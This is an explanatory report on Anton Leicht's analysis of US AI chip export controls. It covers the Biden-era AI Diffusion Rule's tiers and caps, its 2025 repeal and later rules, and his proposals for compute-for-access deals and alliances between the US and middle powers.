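# Anton Leicht on US chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

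## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what replaced it?

Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies the political economy of AI. His Carnegie staff profile, *Anton Leicht*, lists earlier work in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. He also writes *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter largely about "middle powers", meaning advanced economies with no strong independent position in AI, roughly the G20 without the US and China. His writing on export controls deals mostly with what the US lets these countries have, and on what terms. The background is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped four months later.

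An export control is a legal limit on selling or transferring a good or technology abroad, and governments often enforce it through licences. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. BIS uses these licences to ration compute, the computing power that AI firms need to train a model and then run it to answer requests (inference). Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, need the most compute.

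Chips are easier to control this way than most other inputs to AI, such as algorithms, which can be sent by email. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them in plants that depend on American tools and software. Because of this dependence, the US can regulate chips made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip falls under US export law if it is the product of certain US technology or software, or if the main equipment in the plant that made it is.

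BIS first used that hold against Chinese AI in October 2022, when it required licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data with one another more slowly and so fell below the thresholds. A year later BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover those versions and extended the licence requirement to some forty more countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Since November 2023, the date given in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in any country.

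### Allies, capped countries and embargoed countries

The Diffusion Rule went much further, requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. It relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which lawyers and commentators called tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists the 18 allies in the top tier: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in one of these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence once it had certified that it would not pass them on. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (22 by the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion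 Framework*), including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that licence applications for these countries should be refused.

All other countries fell into the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, Poland among them. Each country had the same cumulative cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, regardless of its size. BIS would approve licences by default up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. Washington could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent for a government that gave it formal assurances.

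TPP measures a chip's speed as the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap of 790 million TPP therefore equals about 49,900 H100s, in line with the 50,000 that Perkins Coie gives.

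That many H100s would have made one of the largest clusters anywhere in 2023, but only a modest one by 2026. In March 2025 Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, announced plans for eight buildings there by mid-2026, each designed for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. A GB200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so one full building would have needed more than twice a middle-tier country's three-year allowance.

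| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Authorised national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Authorised national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

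A country could, however, host more compute than the cap, because small orders did not count towards it. A university or a hospital group could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

More important, BIS offered an authorisation to data-centre operators that met its security conditions, and their chips did not count against the host country's cap, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies from the US and the allied countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group. But they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other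 single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. Companies from middle-tier countries could apply only for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time and had its own cap that rose over time.

By 2027 one authorised Indian operator could thus have held more than six times as many chips in India as the cap allowed all the country's licence applicants combined. For a middle-tier country with a serious data-centre industry, the real constraint was probably the conditions for authorisation rather than the headline cap. An operator had to secure its sites to FedRAMP High, the standard the US government applies to cloud services holding its own sensitive data. It also had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain and report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year. National operators also needed an arrangement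 between their government and Washington, and if either government withdrew, BIS could cancel the authorisation.

The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model. It applied at first to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for open weights, which a developer has already made widely available, and one for the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Above it, BIS would by default refuse exports of weights to companies from outside the allied list. Companies from allied countries could still store their own weights in middle-tier countries, in facilities that met the security conditions.

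The rule left it legal to access a model over the internet and to rent out chips for inference, so a bank in Warsaw could have used the best American model. But it would have kept Polish companies from possessing the model's weights and from using authorised operators' data centres to train a controlled model of their own.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

The Biden administration justified the rule partly as a safeguard against misuse. The preamble to the regulation, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites assessments by the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, also said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training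 frontier models in the US and closely allied countries, and counter the evasion of existing controls. Capping every middle-tier country also addressed a weakness in the 2023 controls, which restricted forty countries and left well over a hundred others where smugglers could try to buy chips or Chinese firms could try to rent them.

Critics thought the rule's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in January 2025 that it would undermine the American lead it was meant to protect, since countries facing a cap would have every reason to look for suppliers elsewhere. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, warned of "strategic drift", with countries outside the top tier moving towards China. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports the industry's complaint that the regulation would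 disrupt and harm US companies.

Whether the caps would cause drift was never tested, but the strength of the argument depended on what China could sell. In early 2025 Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand at home, so a country that had reached its cap had few alternatives in the short run. The concern is stronger over five or ten years, because a government planning its infrastructure has to guess what Washington will permit later, and BIS had declined to fix the caps beyond 2027.

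Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It promised a replacement rule. In the meantime, BIS issued three guidance documents, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). They covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models, how companies should guard against diversion, and the legal risks attached to China's own advanced chips.

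### Eighteen months without a replacement

No replacement came that year. The administration made deals with individual governments, beginning with the United Arab Emirates, and later turned to promoting exports of American AI and to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on chip supply chains. The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) advised clients in April 2026 that the worldwide licence requirement still existed in law, although BIS had stopped enforcing it for most destinations. Some exporters wondered whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies had lapsed too, and BIS had to issue guidance confirming that it still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises that guidance.

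Policy on chip sales to China itself changed more sharply. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for it, which in effect stopped sales, but in July it let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the rule's own measure, total processing performance (15,832 against 2,368).

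BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, BIS now reviews applications to export to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delay, that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users, and that an independent American laboratory will test the shipment. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the US. Once American buyers had taken 100,000 H200s, China could in principle have received more than the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country license over three years. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox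 Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). Concern about chips reaching China was high at the time. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new regulation the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the regulation.

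Shipping controls don't stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in a third country, and the new regulation targets this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies from China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media.

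It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as having a high risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. For other destinations, the rules are roughly what they were in 2023. A Polish or Indian company faces no cap, and needs no licence unless it has Chinese owners or large Chinese customers. The control on model weights is also gone. Morrison Foerster point to two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survive: an exemption for chips moving through the manufacturing chain, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which keeps chips made abroad under American jurisdiction wherever they are going. BIS's summary of the new regulation includes no change to the January policy on the H200.

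The regulation of November 2026 is the nearest thing to the replacement promised in May 2025, though it is much narrower. The Diffusion Rule limited nearly everyone to keep China from getting access to chips indirectly. The new regulation covers five countries and one kind of customer, which it treats more strictly because the Diffusion Rule did not restrict renting chips for inference. The list of countries may grow, since BIS has also threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the regulation until 19 January.

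## What did Leicht think the rule and its repeal revealed about US allies?

In June 2025, a month after Washington dropped the rule, Leicht argued in *The Awareness Gap* that it had exposed a weakness in US allies and partners. He thought most of their governments underestimated how fast AI was advancing and so failed to bargain over restrictions that would shape their economies. He says much less about the rule's merits.

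A country that wants to train frontier models, or run them at scale at home, has to import American chips, so its tier under the rule determined how much of either it could do. Leicht argued that a government expecting rapid AI progress would have seen the middle tier as an economic threat and pressed for exceptions, a bigger quota or promotion. He saw almost no government do this, and concluded that the allies did not expect rapid progress. He thought that failing to anticipate it would hurt them more later, because Washington might restrict access to models as well as chips, and because a country that will need far more electricity and data centres in 2028 has to start building years earlier.

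### What the tiers meant for India and the EU

Leicht wrote that the middle tier "spells peril" for any Indian plans to expand computing infrastructure. Others doubted that the cap would matter soon. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts the caps far above Indian demand at the time, so Indian companies could have bought all the chips they wanted for the next few years. Multinationals, however, might have moved technology work from India to countries without caps. In March 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and IT (2025) told parliament that approved suppliers had offered the government's own programme 14,517 processors, less than a third of the number of H100s the cap allowed.

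Private companies had announced much larger projects. Reliance Industries alone planned a three-gigawatt campus in Gujarat for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A gigawatt of AI infrastructure takes hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Barath Harithas, the critic who warned of strategic drift, calculates that the country cap would have allowed about 22,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, he ranks India as the second hardest-hit country, after Malaysia.

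American cloud companies could have filled part of the gap under their own authorisations. But at a meeting between officials and industry in April 2025, an executive at a US chip company warned that the 7 per cent limit might restrict them too (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025, *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*). Leicht was therefore right about India's ambitions, provided that companies such as Reliance meant to build what they had announced.

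The rule divided the EU's single market, which Leicht thought endangered joint European projects. Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) describes similar fears that the controls would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. As in India, though, the immediate need was small. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, said Poland was using less than a tenth of its limit and expected a problem only in the long term, according to the news site Notes from Poland (2025).

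### How governments responded

Leicht claims that the rule "drew no meaningful public reaction" and received little attention at the highest political levels, but this is wrong, at least in Europe. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that MEPs scheduled a debate for 11 February and complained that the US was dividing the single market.

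Poland protested loudest. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes President Andrzej Duda, who expected the decision to harm Poland, and the founder of a Polish AI company, who thought it might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski raised the matter with US Vice President JD Vance in Paris that February, according to a Reuters report reposted in GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski also raised it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Outside Europe, many capped countries "were furious", especially the Gulf states, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis.

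India responded more quietly. The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025) cites official sources who said in January that the government was evaluating the rule's impact. In February Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India, a plan at odds with the caps. Participants in the April meeting, including officials from both countries, broadly agreed that the US should revise the rule. Chaudhuri and Mohanty list the participants' proposals, including caps that would vary with a country's population, AI use and friendliness to the US.

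It is easier to defend a narrower version of Leicht's claim, that some of the governments that complained cared more about their rank than about compute. After the repeal, Sikorski called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's quota had been "five times more than we need". In remarks reproduced in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he explained that the Poles had been annoyed by the sorting of countries into categories. He was measuring the quota against Poland's needs in 2025, a way of thinking Leicht complains about. In July 2025 an Indian MP asked whether the government had sought reclassification or an exemption. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT (2025) replied with the dates the US had issued and rescinded the rule, then described its own AI programme.

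Even so, the allies' restraint is weak evidence of ignorance. The Biden administration announced the rule a week before leaving office, and a government with more than enough chips could reasonably wait for the next administration. Those that waited lost little, because the rule was repealed four months later. Harithas had also predicted that capped countries would accept the rule in public and resent it in private, because they depended on American chips. A government that understood its dependence well might have behaved in the way Leicht took for unawareness.

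### The UAE as the exception

Leicht exempts only the United Arab Emirates from his criticism. He argues that it saw it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and "negotiated the US into changing the diffusion rules". Bean reports in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that the UAE made a preliminary commitment in May 2025 to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027. The chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company planning a five-gigawatt site, and to data centres run by Microsoft and Oracle.

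Leicht says this deal would have been impossible under the Diffusion Rule, and the arithmetic supports him. If the chips were B200s, one year's purchases would equal about 1.1 million H100s. G42 could have held at most 320,000 as an authorised national operator, and only by 2027. Microsoft and Oracle would have needed more than 11 million H100s between them worldwide to place the other 800,000 or so within the 7 per cent limit.

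He also calls the Emirati deal the "acute motivation" for the repeal. That is harder to establish, and the deal was probably one reason among several. The timing fits, since the administration announced the repeal just before Trump's tour of the Gulf, as the Washington think tank CEPA notes. But the compliance deadline forced a decision that week anyway. Officially, the administration cited regulatory burden and diplomatic damage. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. Reuters had reported in April that Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade negotiations. According to Polskie Radio (2025), a Polish correspondent cited this report when politicians in Warsaw credited the repeal to a meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate. Leicht adds a broader motive, that parts of the administration expected to win the AI race by selling more American technology.

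The UAE is also a difficult example for other countries to follow. It was bargaining before the rule existed. In 2024, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell it advanced AI technology on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. Washington loosened the controls for the UAE again in 2026. Just Security suggests that officials wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a supporter in the Iran war, and that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped. Few middle powers can offer anything similar. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis of the repeal also warned that dozens of separate negotiations would exceed the US government's capacity and end in lopsided deals or a logjam.

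### What happens to countries that fall behind

Leicht thinks unprepared middle powers could become dependent on China. He compares AI with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Countries that urgently needed ports or railways accepted ruinous terms from China because they found the conditions attached to Western money and contractors too politically demanding. A government that ignores AI until its businesses demand it might likewise turn to China for data centres, and then be tied to Chinese suppliers.

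Other critics had warned of drift towards China, but they blamed the caps. Leicht thinks a country can drift that way without caps, simply by ordering chips too late, so the repeal did not remove the danger. China's shortage of chips limited this danger too in 2025. Harithas cites a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of that year, while American companies would install 14.3 million accelerators, most of them faster, in the US alone. Chinese models can spread more easily than Chinese hardware, but a country that runs an open Chinese model on Nvidia chips can switch to another model, so it is much less dependent than Leicht fears.

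Countries left behind might also try to slow AI down. They could withhold equipment that chipmakers need, or regulate AI so heavily that its developers earn less abroad and investors put less into new models. Leicht also imagines hostile states sabotaging data centres. He concedes that obstruction would be difficult while the US and China do most of the development, and that restricting equipment might hurt the country that tried it. The Netherlands, his example of a country that could withhold equipment, was in the Diffusion Rule's top tier and had little reason to retaliate against it.

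His bleakest prediction is that a middle power could lose large numbers of jobs to AI run from abroad, with no developers to tax and too little AI of its own to make up the loss. If the US lost the same jobs, it could fund welfare by taxing the companies that build AI, and American consumers would get cheaper goods and services as AI spread through the economy. Leicht fears that middle powers would face mass migration, populism or aggression, and mentions the collapse of the Weimar Republic. He doesn't estimate how many jobs would go or how fast, and the scenario depends on both. If job losses came slowly, a country would have time to adopt AI and find other things to tax. He still held the view a year later, when he told Reed, a podcast host, that most countries would by default "capture all the risk" from frontier models and few of the benefits.

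### Why it should matter to Americans

Leicht argues that European governments' ignorance about AI hurts the US as well as Europe. Washington wants lasting concessions in return for AI so that it can build a stable bloc against China, but a government that undervalues AI won't concede much for it. He compares negotiating with such governments to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when buyers could not foresee what they would be worth. He therefore wants American foreign-policy and security officials to tell allies what they know about AI. He thinks company executives are the wrong messengers, because European policymakers have told him that visits from executives only increased suspicion of hype.

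Leicht's argument is weakest where he assumes that awareness of AI's importance "just makes them want that more", meaning whatever allies import from the US. A buyer who understands how much AI matters will also see the risk of having one supplier, so allies might pay more for American AI while working harder to do without it. After the caps, India's IT minister spoke of developing Indian AI chips by 2029, which the Takshashila Institution thinks may have been a response to American control. By June 2026 Leicht himself had estimated that a frontier model built jointly by US allies would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He told Reed that only such a model would make these countries certain of their position, though he thought it probably wouldn't happen and preferred closer integration with the US.

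### How his view changed in 2025

Leicht published his advice to middle powers on 23 January 2025, ten days after Washington announced the Diffusion Rule. *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* never mentions the rule, though it already says these countries lack "situational awareness". He wrote that they should stay out of the race to build frontier models and get just enough compute for essential inference at home. He thought their best hope was to strengthen industries that AI would make more valuable, such as German or Japanese manufacturing, and use them as leverage to get chips and models before the terms got worse. A country that took this advice had less to fear from a cap on chips than one that hoped to train its own models. By June he considered chips more important, and argued that a country's tier would make a dramatic difference even to a strategy built on inference.

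He had also changed his mind about the politics. In January he thought governments could present his plan as help for existing industries, without convincing anyone that AI would transform the economy. In June he wrote that "the time for clever workarounds seems over". He now thought national leaders had to understand what was coming and make real sacrifices in foreign policy to secure access, but he doubted that any single shock would persuade them. A year later he told Reed that Europeans were rightly "freaking out" about the latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but he still thought political awareness was months behind what the situation required.

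*The Awareness Gap* includes "equitable diffusion rules" among the policies that could benefit both the US and the middle powers, so Leicht's views do not make him an opponent of export controls. He did not explain what would make such rules equitable. He expected the Trump administration to write a new rule, which he saw as an opportunity for countries that the old one had capped. Countries in the top tier could lose out, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested that the US might export more freely where American companies ran the data centres.

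## On what terms does Leicht think the US should supply chips and AI to its allies?

Leicht thinks that the US should sell AI to its allies under long-term agreements that guarantee them its best models, and that the allies should provide data centres and industrial supplies in return. He published the American half of this argument on 5 February 2026 and the allies' half the next day.

### The American side

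The American half is the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht wrote with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar. They want the US to become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative, and they doubt that American companies will manage this on their own. Many foreign buyers can't judge what AI will be worth in the long run. Exporters struggle to coordinate and to finance some projects. They may also choose lucrative customers over strategically important ones, or make quick sales instead of building lasting relationships, for example by selling chips to national AI projects that will probably fail.

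Leicht and his co-authors propose a government programme for US treaty allies and "swing states" in the Global South. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as examples of swing states. The programme would use coordination, diplomacy and financing. To coordinate exports, the government would help exporters form consortia and influence which chips, models and services they offer together. Through diplomacy, officials would stimulate demand, respond to worries about sovereignty and promote common standards. Financing would make projects less risky where capital is short, and speed up those that matter most to US strategy.

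The Trump administration was already preparing something similar. Its American AI Exports Program offers approved consortia help with foreign governments, faster export licensing and priority for federal financing, according to the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. The program had attracted 78 applications by July 2026, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

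Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* recommends focusing the programme on swing states that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese suppliers, since American companies already sell to close allies. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, which already had American suppliers. This is a good objection to subsidising sales to allies, but it has less force against diplomacy, because Leicht describes the allies' problem as making sure they can keep buying what they can buy today.

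### What allies should ask for

In *Import Imperatives*, which covers the allies' side of the argument, Leicht advises middle powers to import frontier models rather than build their own. He thinks second-best AI could seriously handicap them. Companies would lose business to rivals with better systems, governments would struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and lawsuits, and defenders would face attackers using stolen frontier models or near equivalents.

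Building such models takes capital, energy, chips, talent and a large stream of revenue to reinvest, and he thinks every country except the US and China is short of these. The most ambitious projects planned elsewhere would match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He also doubts that a new technical approach would let poorer competitors catch up, because finding one takes many experiments and exploiting it would probably take large data centres too.

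Companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere can still make useful models some way behind the frontier. But Leicht worries that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion may wait years to admit that it won't catch up, and may meanwhile push businesses to use an inferior product. He would rather middle powers competed at using AI well, an argument he and a co-author developed that month in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026).

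Most countries already import AI, through open models, subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access over the internet. Leicht considers all of these unreliable, since developers can change prices and terms or stop releasing open models. He distinguishes three risks:

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | A predatory software company | Contracts and software that let customers switch between models |
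| Throttled supply | OPEC | Several providers running models in different countries, and some data centres at home |
| Complete cutoff | Russia | Secure domestic computing for national security, and an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback |

Leicht thinks countries should work out which risk they are paying to avoid. For instance, a country doesn't need its own models to protect itself from a price rise. Throttling is harder to guard against because countries can't stockpile AI the way they stockpile oil, and a supplier can always blame a shortage of chips. To be safe from a cutoff, a country would have to run its whole economy on its own models and hardware, which he thinks would bankrupt it in peacetime.

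Leicht's advice to importers is in tension with his advice to Washington. The report he co-wrote recommends embedding American technology abroad before alternatives emerge, while *Import Imperatives* advises buyers to avoid lock-in. The two are compatible if buyers can switch between American companies, and CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended common standards in the export programme to allow this. But being able to switch protects a country much better against high prices than against a decision by the US government.

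### How compute for access works

Leicht's main answer to that problem is compute for access. A country offers an American developer or cloud company a site for a data centre, with cheap or guaranteed power. The company pays for the building and chips, and promises in return to sell its frontier models in the host country on the same terms as in the US, which Leicht calls access parity. Governments would negotiate a separate supply for their own use.

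Developers might accept because they are short of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster (Shamir 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). In the June 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Reed, Leicht said a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of capacity built in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Building abroad would also partly protect developers from growing American opposition to data centres.

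Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that a large market alone would give a country much less leverage. Microsoft can supply one more copy of its software at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses scarce chips, so a developer short of them loses little by turning customers away.

The host would have two ways to hold the US to the bargain. If the developer broke its promise, the host could cut off the data centre's power, making it useless. The developer and Nvidia would also have a reason to lobby for an exemption if Washington ordered a restriction. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with companies to treaties with the US government, which might abandon a treaty over an unrelated dispute.

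Leicht's figures for a larger project imply that a gigawatt requires 500,000 to 600,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at a cost of around $50 billion. A company would fight hard to protect an investment of that size. Still, according to Brookings, five American technology companies expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, so no single host would be indispensable.

These figures also suggest that the "equitable diffusion rules" Leicht mentioned in 2025 would have to allow middle-tier countries much more compute than the Diffusion Rule did. The rule's cap for each of these countries was less than a twentieth of a gigawatt. An authorised American operator could have brought in more, but it would have needed at least seven million Blackwell chips worldwide to put a gigawatt in Poland or India without breaking the 7 per cent limit. For most middle-tier countries,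 the rule would have made compute for access impossible on the scale Leicht has in mind.

No country had such a guarantee when Leicht gave the interview. He said the UAE had found it hard enough to get the chips, and that Norway negotiated its large data centre before access to models became urgent. Reed doubted that a guarantee would survive a crisis, since the US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. Leicht replied that this did not breach access parity, because Americans had lost the model too. Parity is meant to stop the US from keeping a model for its own economy. For models that only vetted organisations can use, he thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. So the guarantee would be weakest for the models with the greatest military and intelligence value.

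Another objection, from a reader's comment on Shamir's article, is that American developers must obey the US government wherever their servers are. This would defeat a plan that relied on seizing the models or running them against Washington's wishes. But Leicht's plan only requires companies to have a lot to lose, although a host country that cut the power would also lose the AI it was trying to secure.

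### Alliances based on mutual leverage

Compute for access is an example of the kind of alliance Leicht had welcomed in December 2025, when the State Department announced Pax Silica. That initiative offers allies American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for their chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values have not kept the Western alliance stable through changes of government, and that a country has a better guarantee if it supplies something the US needs. He doubts that a Democratic president would give away the best AI either.

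Joining such an alliance would also be less demanding for the allies than building their own AI. Leicht thinks German voters would more readily accept making industrial components with American AI than paying for a German frontier model. The US would gain too, because it lacks the factories to turn AI into robots and other goods as fast as China can. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale. GPPi reports that Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

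Leicht admits that the approach has serious weaknesses. He had held up a technology deal between the UK and the US as a model, but within a week of the Pax Silica announcement he wrote that the US had stopped implementing the UK deal to win unrelated trade concessions. He later told 80,000 Hours that the concessions concerned food safety standards, and that OpenAI had then backed out of its part of the deal, citing energy prices and copyright. In December he wrote that the US would have to keep other disputes out of its technology deals, and that he had heard no good answer to allies who feared it wouldn't. His later preference for contracts with companies partly answers that fear, but OpenAI's withdrawal counts against this solution too.

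Another weakness is that the US is trying to rebuild at home the industries it wants allies to contribute. Allies might conclude that a deal will last only until American factories are ready, and so hesitate to expand production. Close cooperation could also speed up their replacement. Leicht's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. If ASML helped the US make these machines, the Netherlands might give up its advantage. This has already happened to European companies in China, where local firms learned to make the machinery they once imported.

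He also expects deals to become politically harder to make, because officials can agree one that affects 1 per cent of GDP with little public attention, but not one that affects 20 per cent.

### Why Europe has a weaker claim to chips than China

A country's leverage depends partly on what it would do without American chips. Supporters of sales to China argue that withholding chips drives Chinese companies to develop their own, leaving the US with less influence later. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this argument doesn't apply to Europe, because Europeans would not be making their own chips five years after the US withheld them. The US would therefore lose less by refusing Europe than by refusing China, and he thinks it might sell to China while turning away its allies.

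This is a prediction about American policy, and Leicht does not say that the US should sell chips to China. He has not argued at length about whether it should. He set the export control debate aside in the interview, and none of the 12 posts he published in *Threading the Needle* between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026 is about it.

The contrast also depends on the disputed assumption that refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies makes them develop their own faster. If they would develop them just as fast either way, the US would lose only sales by refusing, as it would in Europe. The contrast also fits India less well than some other middle powers, because India wants to develop its own AI chips too. An ally could strengthen its position by starting a chip industry, which is the kind of expensive sovereignty project that Leicht usually advises against.

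American policy still favours the allies. A Polish company can normally import a Blackwell B200 without a licence. The chip is too powerful to qualify for the relaxed rule on sales to China, so BIS presumes that it should refuse a licence to sell one to a Chinese buyer.

### The $500 billion alternative

Leicht expects that to change if the allies try to build a frontier model of their own. He worked out what this would take in June 2026, days after the withdrawal of Fable. If frontier AI decides which countries are rich and secure, and the US is an unreliable supplier, then only a country with its own frontier model is safe, Leicht argues in *The Moonshot*. He estimates a total of about $500 billion over four years and stresses that his figures are rough. They break down as follows:

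| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |

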